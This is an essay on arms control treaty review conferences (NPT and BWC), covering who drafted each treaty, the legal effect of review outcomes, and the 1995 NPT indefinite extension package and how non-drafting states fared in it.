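# Review conferences as a voice for states that did not draft the treaty

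## What is a review conference, and who was left out of the drafting?

A review conference is a meeting of all the parties to a treaty, usually held every five years, at which they examine how the treaty is working and try to agree on further steps. The best-known examples come from two arms control treaties. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits every other party to do without nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons for all parties. The United States and the Soviet Union controlled the text of both treaties. Other states could propose changes if they sat on the right committee, and after that they could either sign or stay out.

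Most of the NPT's current parties joined after the first review conference. Review conferences are their main regular opportunity to press for changes to rules they did not write. Proposals for a few leading powers to draft an AI treaty and then open it to all other states raise the same problem.

### The two clauses

Article VIII(3) of the NPT, as quoted in the NPT Review Conference's *Final Document of the Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty*, requires the parties to meet in Geneva five years after entry into force "to review the operation of this Treaty" and assure themselves that "the purposes of the Preamble and the provisions of the Treaty are being realized". This first conference was automatic. On paper, each later one depends on a majority of the parties, who may obtain it at five-year intervals by applying to the depositary governments, the three states (the United States,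 the Soviet Union and Britain) that keep the treaty's official papers.

Article XII of the BWC, reproduced in full in *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), follows a similar pattern. A majority of the parties can bring the review forward from the five-year mark. The parties must consider "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention" and the progress of negotiations on chemical weapons. Article XII mentions only one conference, but the parties have continued to hold them.

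Neither clause lets the conference change the treaty or sets a consequence for a negative verdict. Agreements the parties reach at a review are politically binding, meaning that other states expect the parties to keep them, but they create no new obligations under treaty law.

### Who wrote the NPT, and who wanted it reviewed

The negotiation took place in Geneva in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly. Each tabled its own draft in 1965. From the autumn of 1966 they worked out the difficult articles in confidential talks with each other, and they presented identical texts to the committee in August 1967 and identical revised texts in January 1968. Other members could comment, but the co-chairmen did the drafting. Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, acknowledged this in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred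 and Seventy-Third Meeting* (1968), saying that the draft would go to the United Nations "on the authority and under the signature of the originators of the text".

A drafting state was the first to propose a review conference. Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, a history by a former Soviet diplomat, traces the review clause to the American draft of August 1965. The American delegate explained that the conference was a response to the many governments that had insisted on linking non-proliferation to cuts in existing nuclear stocks. The Soviet draft a month later had no such conference, but it included an amendment procedure, which the American draft lacked. In March 1966 the United Arab Republic (as Egypt then called itself) proposed having both. According to Timerbaev, non-nuclear governments saw the two devices as ways to weaken the nuclear powers' position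 and reduce the discrimination built into the treaty.

Moscow worried that a review could weaken the treaty's basic obligations, and in December 1966 Soviet negotiators proposed wording to prevent this. The Americans replied with a simpler formula about ensuring that the treaty's goals were being met. The joint text of August 1967 provided for only one conference. The Soviet delegation, on instructions from Moscow, later rejected the idea of a conference every five years, arguing that repeated reviews would destabilise the treaty.

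Sweden solved this with its amendment of 8 February 1968, under which further conferences would be held if a majority wanted them. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting* (1968), Myrdal argued that amendments would be very hard to obtain once the treaty was in force, and that a periodic chance to look at the situation again would give some relief. Review was thus a substitute for an amendment power that non-drafting states knew they could hardly ever use.

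The remaining element came from Britain, whose minister, Fred Mulley, wanted the parties to review the preamble as well as the articles. He argued in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1968) that the preamble went further on disarmament than Article VI, which commits the parties to negotiate on ending the arms race. A conference that reviewed only the articles would have had less to hold the nuclear powers to.

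The co-chairmen accepted both changes. According to a US State Department cable from early 1968, the main objective in taking the Swedish amendments was "to line up non-aligned support for NPT". The United States made the concession to win signatures, and nobody in Washington had concluded that non-nuclear states ought to share control of the treaty. That motive does not make the concession worthless, and the Soviet resistance suggests that at least one drafting state thought it might work against its interests.

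### Who wrote the BWC

The BWC began with a British proposal for a treaty on biological weapons alone. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, the Soviet Union and many neutral and non-aligned states objected to separating biological from chemical weapons, until the Soviet Union reversed its position on 30 March 1971 and submitted its own biological-only draft. On 5 August, the United States submitted a draft, and the Soviet Union and six allies submitted another. The two drafts, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*, differ only in their titles. The published *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of Bacteriological Weapons* (1971) of 28 September had twelve sponsors, all of them NATO members or Soviet allies. According to the United Nations account of the convention's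 history, the General Assembly then approved it by 110 votes to none, with one abstention.

It is less clear who asked for Article XII than who asked for the NPT's review clause. The five-year interval, the Geneva venue and the statement of purpose are so close to Article VIII(3) of the NPT that the sponsors very probably took the clause from that treaty, which they had finished three years earlier. The reference to chemical weapons looks like a concession to the states that had opposed dealing with biological weapons separately, since it gave them a date on which to ask about progress on chemical weapons. Both points are inferences from the wording.

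### Degrees of exclusion

"Non-drafting" covers states in very different positions. Those with a seat on the Geneva committee had some influence over the text. Mulley told his colleagues that committee proposals had largely shaped the January 1968 revision, and Sweden got nearly everything in its first set of amendments, including the words on periodic review. A declassified US State Department document lists amendments from Brazil, Britain, Italy, Romania, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic in the last two months of committee work.

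Myrdal's account is less positive than Mulley's. She said Sweden was holding back suggestions that it knew were "doomed to be unacceptable". She pointed out that Mexico had proposed an obligation to pursue disarmament talks with all speed and to reach further agreements, and that the co-chairmen had kept only the obligation to pursue talks. They had also passed over Sweden's proposals on safeguards (the inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use). Sweden wanted the nuclear powers to place their civilian plants under inspection step by step, and it wanted controls on exports to those powers too. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since committee members could improve the treaty where the changes did not bind the drafting states much more tightly.

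States without a seat had more limited ways to influence the draft. West Germany and Spain sent memoranda. Switzerland sent a note saying it could join only if most states capable of building nuclear weapons also joined. Yugoslavia got an addition to the preamble when the draft reached the General Assembly in the spring of 1968. States that joined later had no way to influence the draft, and some were not yet independent. Kazakhstan, which joined in the early 1990s, was part of the Soviet Union when Moscow co-wrote the text.

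States that joined the treaty late were not always weak. France left its seat on the committee empty, China never had one, and both joined the NPT only in 1992. But the co-chairmen had defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so both joined with that status. It gave them a veto over amendments, which Sweden did not have despite its years of work on the text. India, by contrast, took part throughout the negotiation but has never joined.

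### Review, amendment and withdrawal

A government that dislikes the text of a treaty it belongs to can try to amend it, leave the treaty, or complain at a review conference. The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* introduced the standard terms for these choices. Dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and press for improvement (voice). A complaint carries more weight when the member making it could plausibly leave.

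Amendment gives states a voice with legal effect, but the NPT's amendment procedure is close to unusable. A third of the parties can force an amendment conference. The amendment then needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections. Even then, because of a Romanian proposal, it applies only to states that ratify it. *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005) is an inside account of the 1995 conference by Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over it, and Randy Rydell. In the preface, Dhanapala calls the amendment procedure "seemingly impossible" and puts his hopes in other ways of adapting the treaty.

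Article X lets a party leave the treaty if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, which seems meant for wartime emergencies. Myrdal tried to widen it. In February 1968 she suggested to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that if a review conference made it plain that the nuclear powers had blatantly disregarded the treaty's disarmament aims, parties might come to regard that as an extraordinary event. A month later she complained that the link between review and withdrawal was still uncertain, and the final text did not settle it. If the drafting states had accepted her reading, each review would have carried an implied threat of withdrawal. As things stand, a state that loses the argument at a review can leave only if it is willing to defend, on its own, the claim that its supreme interests are at stake.

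The NPT gave non-drafting states only one further source of leverage. Its original term was twenty-five years, after which a majority of the parties would decide how long to extend it. They made that decision in 1995, and the package of decisions adopted with it is the main test of what non-drafting states can obtain when the others need their agreement.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Here, a treaty is legitimate when states accept its right to bind them. They may accept it because they took part in making the rules, or had a fair chance to. They may also accept it because the treaty delivers what it promised, whoever wrote it. Political scientists often call the first input legitimacy and the second output legitimacy. A treaty drafted by a few powers starts with a deficit of input legitimacy, and the case for review conferences is that later participation, or better results, can make up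 for it.

A state can take part in negotiations and still object to the result. Myrdal took part in the 1968 negotiations, and her central complaint was about results. She asked how non-nuclear states could accept a permanent obligation while the nuclear powers kept on building. The 2026 NPT review is a recent example. In the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the organisation's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reported that all parties felt the process had been "transparent and inclusive". She helped to run the meeting, so her verdict may be generous. The conference did not produce an agreed text, and Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites experts who think the treaty survives "with diminished legitimacy".

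### How a conference runs

A preparatory committee open to all parties starts work years before the conference, settling the agenda and procedure and trying to narrow differences. For the 2026 NPT review, it met in Vienna in 2023, Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2025, as listed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The conference lasts about four weeks for the NPT and about three for the BWC. After a general debate, NPT parties divide the articles among three Main Committees, as the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) describes, while BWC parties have used a single Committee of the Whole. The parties aim to produce a final document, sometimes with a final declaration that goes through the treaty article by article.

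States negotiate largely in groups that date from the Cold War: a Western group, an Eastern group and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing states. The groups also divide the conference offices among themselves. At the 2011 BWC review, the Netherlands held the presidency, Indonesia chaired the Committee of the Whole and Hungary chaired the drafting committee. Small missions need the groups because few delegations can staff every committee, but a small state's concern may be lost in its group's common position before the drafting states hear it.

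Parties adopt the result by consensus, which means that nobody formally objects. They can vote, but they avoid it. In 1985, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, the non-aligned and neutral states had two draft resolutions ready, one for a moratorium on nuclear tests and one for a freeze on nuclear arms. They agreed not to put them to a vote, because a vote would have ended any chance of an agreed declaration, and the drafts went into the final document as an attachment. Consensus gives the smallest late joiner and the United States the same power to block, but a state that is content with the treaty as it stands loses less from a blocked text than one that wants change.

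Attendance is high, with 175 of the 178 NPT parties present in 1995. Accounts differ on whether that conference adopted a final declaration. Reaching Critical Will lists it among those that did, but Timerbaev and the conference's chair, Dhanapala, both report that it did not, and their account is more credible.

The BWC's parties have agreed more often. UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention* lists one interruption, in 2001, when the parties suspended their review and resumed it a year later. Rissanen (2002), in *Left in Limbo*, called the suspension unprecedented. BWPP, a network of groups that monitors the convention, counted 155 parties by the 2006 review. Later reviews produced a declaration in 2011 (Gandhi, 2012), understandings in 2016 (UNODA, *Science and technology*), and decisions at the ninth review in 2022 (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025).

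| Treaty | Year | Parties, where reported | Agreed outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1975 | 91 | Yes |
| NPT | 1980 | 112 | No |
| NPT | 1985 | 131 | Yes |
| NPT | 1990 | 140 | No |
| NPT | 1995 | 178 | No final declaration, but the 1995 package |
| NPT | 2000 | – | Yes |
| NPT | 2005 | – | No |
| NPT | 2010 | – | Yes, except the review section, which the president issued on his own responsibility |
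| NPT | 2015 | – | No |
| NPT | 2022 | – | No |
| NPT | 2026 | 191 | No |
| BWC | 1980 | – | Yes |
| BWC | 1986 | – | Yes |
| BWC | 1991 | – | Yes |
| BWC | 1996 | – | Yes |
| BWC | 2001–02 | – | No final declaration, but a programme of annual meetings |
| BWC | 2006 | 155 | Yes |
| BWC | 2011 | – | Yes |
| BWC | 2016 | – | Yes |
| BWC | 2022 | – | Yes |

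## What can a review conference change without amending the treaty?

A review conference cannot change a treaty's text, but the states taking part are its parties, and their shared view of what it means carries weight under international law. A review therefore has some legal effect, though a narrower one than many supporters have hoped for.

### Agreement on what a treaty means

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties, sets out the general rule of interpretation. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Paragraph 3(a) requires the interpreter also to take into account any later agreement between the parties on the treaty's interpretation or application, called a subsequent agreement. Paragraph 3(b) requires the same for subsequent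 practice, meaning what the parties do in applying the treaty, if it establishes that they agree on its meaning. The NPT and the BWC entered into force before the Vienna Convention, but the International Court of Justice treats Article 31 as customary law, so the rule applies to them too.

It was long unclear how the rule works for review conferences. The International Law Commission (2018), a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects, addressed the question in a set of conclusions with a long commentary. The conclusions are not a treaty, and governments only took note of them and commended them to anyone who has to interpret a treaty (UN General Assembly, *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, 2018).

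According to the Commission, a subsequent agreement requires a common understanding that the parties are aware of and accept. It does not have to be legally binding, and a court can use a non-binding text to interpret the treaty. If one party takes a conflicting position, there is no agreement on that point while the conflict lasts.

Courts give the parties a lot of room to interpret a treaty, and an agreed reading may even go beyond the ordinary meaning of the words. But an interpretation cannot amend the treaty, and the Commission admits that the line between the two is sometimes hard to find. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has held that an agreement on "application" cannot create new obligations or prolong obligations that are due to expire. When governments negotiated the Vienna Convention, they voted by 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete a draft article under which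 practice alone could modify a treaty. The European Court of Human Rights has since come close to accepting such a change, over the death penalty, but the Commission concludes that states and courts have not generally recognised that practice can modify a treaty. One reason is that informal changes would get around a treaty's own amendment procedure. This reason is especially strong for the NPT, because the nuclear-weapon states can veto amendments.

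### When a consensus text counts

The Commission's test for a decision by a conference of parties is whether it expresses "agreement in substance between the parties regarding the interpretation of a treaty", whatever its form or the procedure for adopting it.

So the text has to be about the treaty's meaning. At the 1991 BWC review, for example, the parties specified that Article I, which prohibits biological agents without saying whom or what they must harm, covers agents "harmful to plants and animals, as well as humans". By contrast, a decision by the parties to the tobacco control convention listed taxes and fees that governments might use to pay for regulating tobacco products. The Commission reads this as an implicit agreement that such charges are compatible with the convention, but no government has to introduce any of them. Conferences produce many texts of this second kind, and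 the parties often intend them to have no legal significance.

The parties must also actually agree, which consensus does not guarantee. UN lawyers have advised that a state can join a consensus while declaring that it does not accept parts of the text. In 2002 Australia formally objected to guidelines on invasive species that the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity were discussing, but the president declared the guidelines adopted anyway. Whether or not this followed the rules of procedure, the Commission considers that a decision cannot count as a subsequent agreement if a party rejects its substance.

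A decision by the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste shows how much a conference can do when nobody objects. Amendments to the convention need acceptance by three-fourths of the parties, but the text did not make clear whether this meant the parties at the time of the vote or the larger number that included those that had joined since. In 2011, after delegates argued over whether settling this question itself required an amendment, the conference chose the earlier count, which made the threshold easier to reach. Japan accepted the decision but put on record that it accepted the reading only in this instance, which weakens the decision as a precedent.

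An agreed interpretation is fairly durable. The parties can replace it together, but good faith prevents any one of them from simply disowning it. If they later apply the treaty inconsistently, however, that suggests they never meant to settle its meaning.

### Political commitments and extended understandings

In a 1987 article on treaty review conferences, Burrus Carnahan similarly argued that review declarations are not binding in themselves but "may have juridical significance, especially as a source of authoritative interpretations of the treaty". The International Law Commission quotes the article.

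Nicholas Sims (2007), in *New Hope after the Sixth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention*, describes how governments use BWC reviews to make politically binding commitments, such as the yearly declarations of laboratories and other facilities, and to record "extended understandings" of what each article implies. Sims sees both as ways for the convention to develop from within, by drawing out what is already implicit in the text. In his view, as long as this process inspires confidence, it removes the need for amendments or new legal obligations.

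Agreed interpretations and promises of new activity have different legal effects, however. An understanding about the meaning of an article can qualify as a subsequent agreement under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention. A promise to submit a form every year adds a new activity, and its legal force is much harder to establish. The BWC secretariat's definition of an "additional understanding or agreement" includes statements that interpret a provision, but also instructions, guidelines and recommendations on how to implement one, so an entry on the secretariat's list is not necessarily an agreed interpretation.

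Review conferences can also create bodies and schedule meetings without amending the treaty. The 2006 BWC review conference set up a support unit with three full-time staff. The 2022 conference established a working group to strengthen the convention "in all its aspects", according to the group's draft report.

### The 1996 understanding on use

Article I of the BWC commits each party "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also covers weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Article III prohibits transferring these items or helping, encouraging or inducing others to get them. By Sims's count, the two articles prohibit nine activities, but using biological weapons is not one of them. The Geneva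 Protocol of 1925 already dealt with use. It began as a ban on gas warfare, and the United Nations history of the BWC records that Poland suggested adding biological methods. By 1971 the Protocol bound many but not all states.

The parties closed this gap with a sentence in the final declaration of the 1996 review conference, and they reaffirmed the point at the Seventh BWC Review Conference (2011). In the 2011 text, they state that "the use by the States Parties, in any way and under any circumstances", of biological agents or toxins for anything other than "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" is "effectively a violation of Article I".

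In nearly every real case, reading Article I to prohibit use is interpretation rather than the addition of a new prohibition. A state can hardly use a biological weapon that it has not first made, acquired or kept, and each of those acts already breaches Article I. If a state lawfully keeps an agent, say for testing vaccines, retaining it becomes a breach once the government decides to release it on an enemy, because the stock no longer has a peaceful justification. The word "effectively" fits this reasoning, since use amounts to a violation through the acts that Article I does list.

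The opposite argument is that the drafters listed the acts they wanted to prohibit and left out use, knowing that the Geneva Protocol covered it. The 1996 understanding also makes a difference in some unlikely situations. A state that bombed a foreign laboratory to spread the pathogens inside would arguably have used agents that it never possessed. Article I alone might not cover that act, but the 1996 understanding does. It also gave BWC parties that had not joined the Geneva Protocol an explicit statement on use, which neither treaty had applied to them.

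Courts allow considerable room in what counts as a subsequent agreement, so the understanding very probably qualifies. It is specific, it concerns the scope of a named article, and the parties have repeated it. Pearson, in *The Fifth BTWC Review Conference*, wrote that the 1996 review had "successfully addressed" the issue and that the next review needed to reaffirm the wording. That review, in 2001–02, produced no declaration in which to do so. According to Sims, the parties made up for this in 2006 by individually reaffirming their most significant earlier understandings.

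Pearson's argument for using the method again is less convincing. States negotiating a protocol to the BWC had proposed language on pests and on vectors, the organisms that carry disease. He thought some of this language would change the scope of the convention, which the negotiators had no mandate to do, and he suggested that the 2001 review deal with these issues in its declaration. But it is hard to see why language that would change the convention's scope in a protocol would only interpret the convention in a declaration.

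### The legal status of the 1995 decisions

On 11 May 1995 the NPT parties adopted three decisions without a vote. The decisions, reproduced in the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Final Document* (1995), have different legal bases.

The extension decision used a power in Article X(2) of the NPT, which required the parties to decide by majority, after twenty-five years, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Decision 3 states that "as a majority exists among States party to the Treaty for its indefinite extension", the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely". This binds every party, including those that would have preferred a shorter term, because each accepted Article X when it joined. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has held that interpretation cannot prolong obligations that are due to expire. If that is right, the parties could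 not have extended the NPT by interpretation.

Decision 1, on strengthening the review process, also relies partly on the treaty, citing Article VIII(3) for holding a conference every five years. Its other provisions are organisational, such as holding a preparatory meeting, normally of ten working days, in each of the three years before a review conference.

Decision 2, which sets out principles and objectives for non-proliferation and disarmament, does not rest on any comparable power. Most of its paragraphs describe what states "should" do. The nuclear-weapon states "reaffirm their commitment, as stated in article VI", to negotiate on disarmament, a duty they already had. The decision then lists measures that are "important in the full realization and effective implementation of article VI", including the completion of a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996.

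The parties disagree about how the three decisions relate. ACRONYM's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000) describes them as a "politically binding package". Many have argued that the extension was conditional on the other two decisions, since the conference adopted those first. The nuclear-weapon states and their allies prefer to treat each decision as independent. Thomas Graham, then general counsel of the US arms control agency but writing in a personal capacity, had argued that an extension conference "may not impose new and substantive conditions" for continuing the treaty.

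Graham was not a neutral observer, but the text supports him on this point. Article X(2) let the parties decide only how long the treaty would last. Decision 3 mentions the other two decisions only in its preamble, where the conference is "emphasizing" them, and it does not say that the extension lapses if the nuclear-weapon states fall short. The order in which the decisions were adopted is evidence of what governments wanted politically, but it is not enough to create a legal condition.

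Decision 2 may still have legal relevance. The International Law Commission rejects the idea that a conference without the power to bind can produce only political commitments, and it cites Daniel Joyner's 2011 book on interpreting the NPT among works that say such decisions can embody subsequent agreements. Decision 2 could be an agreement on how Article VI applies. South Africa, which put forward the idea of the principles, said that they "would not be an amendment of the Treaty", which is compatible with treating them as interpretation. But the wording mostly urges action rather than requiring it, and ACRONYM attributes the lack of a final declaration in 1995 to the parties' opposing positions on disarmament. The most defensible reading is that Decision 2 helps to show what negotiating in good faith under Article VI involves, but created no separate duty to finish negotiating a test ban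 by 1996. On this reading, a nuclear-weapon state that refused even to discuss a test ban would have had a weaker legal case after 1995.

The resolution on the Middle East that accompanied the decisions is even weaker as an interpretation of the treaty, because it mostly "calls upon" states to act. By 1998 the United States and Egypt openly disagreed about its role and status.

### What no review can do

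No review conference can impose a new legal duty on a party that objects. The party can block the text, and if the president adopts it over a formal objection, as happened to Australia, it is not a subsequent agreement because not all the parties agreed to it. Even an interpretation that every party accepts is not necessarily binding, because the International Law Commission treats it as one aid to interpretation among several. To create a new duty, states must amend the treaty or conclude another one, and generally only the states that accept it are bound. A treaty can give a conference greater powers, as Article X(2) did over the NPT's duration, but each party has then consented in advance.

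This protects small states and the drafting states from each other, but a small state is protected only if it speaks up. Silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. The World Trade Organization's appeals body gave a possible example, which is taking part in a forum where others discuss a practice. The Commission warns that acceptance by silence is not easy to establish, but the rule still favours governments with enough lawyers to notice what is at stake in a late-night draft. States that join later are worse placed, since they probably take on the interpretations that existing parties have already settled along with the treaty. A government that joined the BWC in 2000, for example, had no say in Article I or the 1996 understanding on use.

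## What did non-drafting states win when the NPT was extended in 1995?

In 1995 the NPT required its parties to decide how long the treaty would last, a power that ordinary review conferences do not have. The decision was by majority vote, and the nuclear-weapon states had no veto. The parties made the treaty permanent, and non-drafting states obtained a fuller review process, a set of disarmament goals and a resolution on the Middle East at the same time. How good a bargain this was depends on whether non-drafting states could have blocked a permanent extension, and the vote count suggests that they could not.

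### Why the treaty had an expiry date

Article X(2) allowed the parties to extend the treaty only indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, so they could not let it lapse after its first twenty-five years.

*Networked Nonproliferation*, Onderco's study drawing on interviews and declassified documents, describes the clause limiting the treaty's term as a concession to America's European allies. The American draft of 1965 had no time limit. Officials in Washington expected the promise of a review conference to satisfy governments that disliked a permanent commitment, but several allies wanted more. West Germany feared that its industry would fall behind in nuclear technology. Italy's delegate warned against locking future generations in "an iron corset", and Italy proposed a renewable term, with any state free to leave at the end of it on six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected this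 easy exit, so the final text set a twenty-five-year term without it. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a history of the negotiations, thinks the length reflected the age of the nuclear era, then barely twenty-five years.

By 1995 these allies supported a permanent treaty. Onderco attributes the change partly to American military help and security guarantees, and partly to a growing dislike of nuclear weapons in Europe. Most of the states that now wanted to use the time limit were non-aligned, and many had played no part in getting it into the treaty.

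Any option needed the votes of a majority of all parties, whether or not they attended, which meant 90 of 178. A government that stayed away or abstained therefore made every option harder to pass, and the treaty had no provision for what would happen if no option reached 90.

Dhanapala, the conference president, confirms in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) that 175 parties took part. In *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, Rauf and Johnson (1995) count 174 when the decision was made, because North Korea had walked out on 9 May.

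### Three proposals

Of the 116 parties that spoke in the opening debate, Rauf and Johnson counted about 80 that backed indefinite extension in some form, ten that opposed it and seven that supported alternatives. The rest did not commit themselves. Three proposals had been submitted by the deadline of 6 p.m. on 5 May.

Canada's draft said only that the treaty would continue in force indefinitely, so delegates called it the "naked" extension. Britain had supplied the wording a month earlier, at a Geneva meeting of 39 mostly Western and Eastern European states.

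Mexico also proposed an indefinite extension, but with recommendations attached. It wanted a ban on nuclear tests, a ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs), an end to the production of nuclear weapons, and guarantees for states without them. Future reviews would set specific goals, with deadlines where possible. An earlier Mexican draft had left the length of the extension open.

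Indonesia and ten other states proposed extending the treaty for successive twenty-five-year periods, each starting automatically unless a majority voted to stop. The next extension conference would have met in 2020. The other ten states were Iran, Jordan, Malaysia, Mali, Myanmar, Nigeria, North Korea, Papua New Guinea, Thailand and Zimbabwe. According to the United Nations record, Malaysia's delegate argued that the proposal would in effect have made the treaty indefinite while giving the parties a legal basis for judging the nuclear-weapon states.

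The proposal for a rolling extension came to the conference late and had no united bloc behind it. Nigeria had preferred one short extension, and Venezuela had its own version of a twenty-five-year term. Egypt would not endorse any option without progress towards Israeli membership. Non-aligned ministers met at Bandung, in Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April, during the conference's second week, but failed to agree on a common position. Rauf and Johnson think the proposal might have attracted wider support if the movement's leaders had put it forward months earlier.

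### The votes for a permanent treaty

Canada began collecting signatures for its draft on 19 April. It had 65 by 1 May, 90 on 4 May and 103 on 5 May, when it presented the text. Dhanapala and Rydell give the 5 May figure as 104, but the official record lists 103, plus eight states that signed later. The total was therefore 111 by the day of the decision, 21 more than the treaty required.

The list grew slowly partly because some governments that favoured extending the treaty permanently delayed joining it. Rauf and Johnson name Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland among those that feared an early majority would cut short the talks on disarmament and review. Their delay helped the non-aligned states, though it lasted only until early May.

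Dhanapala and Rydell maintain that the result of a vote was still uncertain, since Mexico's draft appealed to many of the sponsors of Canada's. The Acronym Institute, which monitored the conference, also thought that a vote "could have proved extremely messy". But Mexico's draft would also have made the treaty permanent, so sponsors who switched to it could have added recommendations to the extension without shortening it. The delegations had broadly agreed to vote on all the proposals at once and, if none reached a majority, to drop the least popular and vote again. If they had dropped Mexico's draft, most of its supporters would presumably have gone back to Canada's.

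Malaysia and Nigeria both told the conference that a free or secret vote would have gone differently. Non-aligned states had demanded a secret ballot as protection against pressure, while the Western and Eastern groups wanted each state to vote openly, and the dispute was never settled. Some governments that were ready to support a permanent treaty also wanted secrecy, so some sponsors of Canada's text may have had hidden doubts. But those doubts would have had to be widespread to change the result. Of the 178 parties, 67 had not signed Canada's text. Even if all of them had voted for the rolling extension, including North Korea and the three that never came, it would have needed another 23 votes from states that had publicly sponsored a permanent treaty.

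The size of the majority was less certain. *The Politics of NPT Extension* (2023), written before the conference and later posted by an online archive, forecast that a simple majority was within reach but that consensus was unlikely. The paper described a two-thirds majority as a strong vote of confidence in the treaty, possible only if the nuclear-weapon states first made significant progress on arms control. Canada's list was eight short of the 119 states that made up two-thirds of the 178 parties. A vote along those lines would have bound more than a third of the parties to a permanent treaty they had not publicly supported. The package let the nuclear-weapon states avoid such a vote.

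### How the package came together

The nuclear-weapon states made their first concessions before the conference opened. In the Geneva negotiations on a test-ban treaty, the United States stopped insisting on a right to withdraw after ten years, and Britain and France gave up their claim to test in exceptional circumstances. On 11 April the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 984, on assurances to states without nuclear weapons. Non-aligned states had asked for legally binding guarantees, which Britain and France resisted. Dhanapala and Rydell describe these moves as a "lowest cost strategy" and say it was combined with high-level visits to almost every capital.

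South Africa's position changed in the same months. Its diplomats had favoured a rolling extension, which would continue only if states voted to renew it at the end of each period, and its governing party had wanted a single short extension. Onderco reports that Thabo Mbeki, then deputy president, overruled both after meeting the American vice president, Al Gore, in late February 1995. On 19 April, South Africa's foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, told the conference that his country would support indefinite extension. He also called for a stronger review process and a statement of principles to serve as a "yardstick" of how well states were keeping their obligations.

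Dhanapala thought the speech offered a way to satisfy states that accepted permanent extension but wanted more on disarmament. He asked the South Africans to start drafting, and in the second week he convened a private group of 25 delegations to negotiate the text. It included all five nuclear-weapon states, the coordinators of the regional and political groups, and critics such as Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia and Mexico. The other 150 delegations depended on their coordinators for news. Dhanapala defends the small group as the only practical way to negotiate, and his choice of members was reasonably balanced. Still, most states that had joined a treaty drafted by others again had no direct part in negotiating the text.

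South Africa supplied 23 draft principles, which the group bargained over line by line. The eighth draft, on 30 April, still included a section on the review process. Dhanapala moved that section into a separate decision to speed up agreement. Germany and others contributed to the decision, and Dhanapala had a summary ready by 4 May.

Indonesia, which led the campaign for rolling extensions, strongly influenced the package that replaced them. Its foreign minister, Ali Alatas, met Dhanapala on 5 May and proposed explicitly linking the documents. Three days later Indonesia asked for preparatory meetings of ten working days instead of one week, and for a list of disarmament objectives in the review decision. It got the longer meetings, but the objectives went into the principles document, which is why that document's title became "Principles and Objectives".

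Dhanapala wrote the extension decision himself. In his draft of 7 May, the conference decided "by consensus" that a majority supported extending the treaty indefinitely. Some delegations objected because they would acknowledge the majority but did not want to appear part of it, so he removed the two words. In the final version, the treaty continues indefinitely because a majority favours indefinite extension, and a government could accept that statement while still thinking the majority was wrong.

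### The Arab draft on Israel

On 9 May, with the three decisions nearly finished, 14 Arab states submitted a draft resolution on Israel, which had not joined the NPT and ran nuclear plants without international inspection. They wanted the conference to express deep concern about those plants and to call on Israel by name to join without delay. Egypt had told Washington in 1994 that it would not support a long extension unless Israel first took a concrete step towards membership. Direct talks between Egypt and Israel had produced no such step.

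The United States would not accept a text that singled out Israel, which it said could damage the Middle East peace process. Dhanapala postponed the decision by another day while diplomats, joined by President Clinton from Moscow, looked for a compromise. Onderco describes the result as a bargain in which the United States made concessions to Egypt in return for Egypt going along with an extension without a vote. He also finds that Egypt's presidency and its foreign ministry wanted opposite things.

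The compromise did not name Israel, and the Arab states refused to sponsor it. At Dhanapala's request, the three depositary governments, the United States, Russia and Britain, sponsored it instead, although the resolution existed only because Arab states had demanded one. Their sponsorship made the text harder for them to disown.

Iran then objected to an endorsement of the peace process, which delayed the final meeting by almost two hours while delegates changed the wording. Dhanapala opened the meeting shortly after noon on 11 May. He put all three decisions to the conference together, heard no objection and declared them adopted. For the resolution, which delegations had received that morning in English only, the conference waived its rule that delegates should have a text for 24 hours before acting on it. By his own account, Dhanapala brought down his gavel "with remarkable speed". A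 delegation that needed a translation or instructions from its capital had almost no chance to object.

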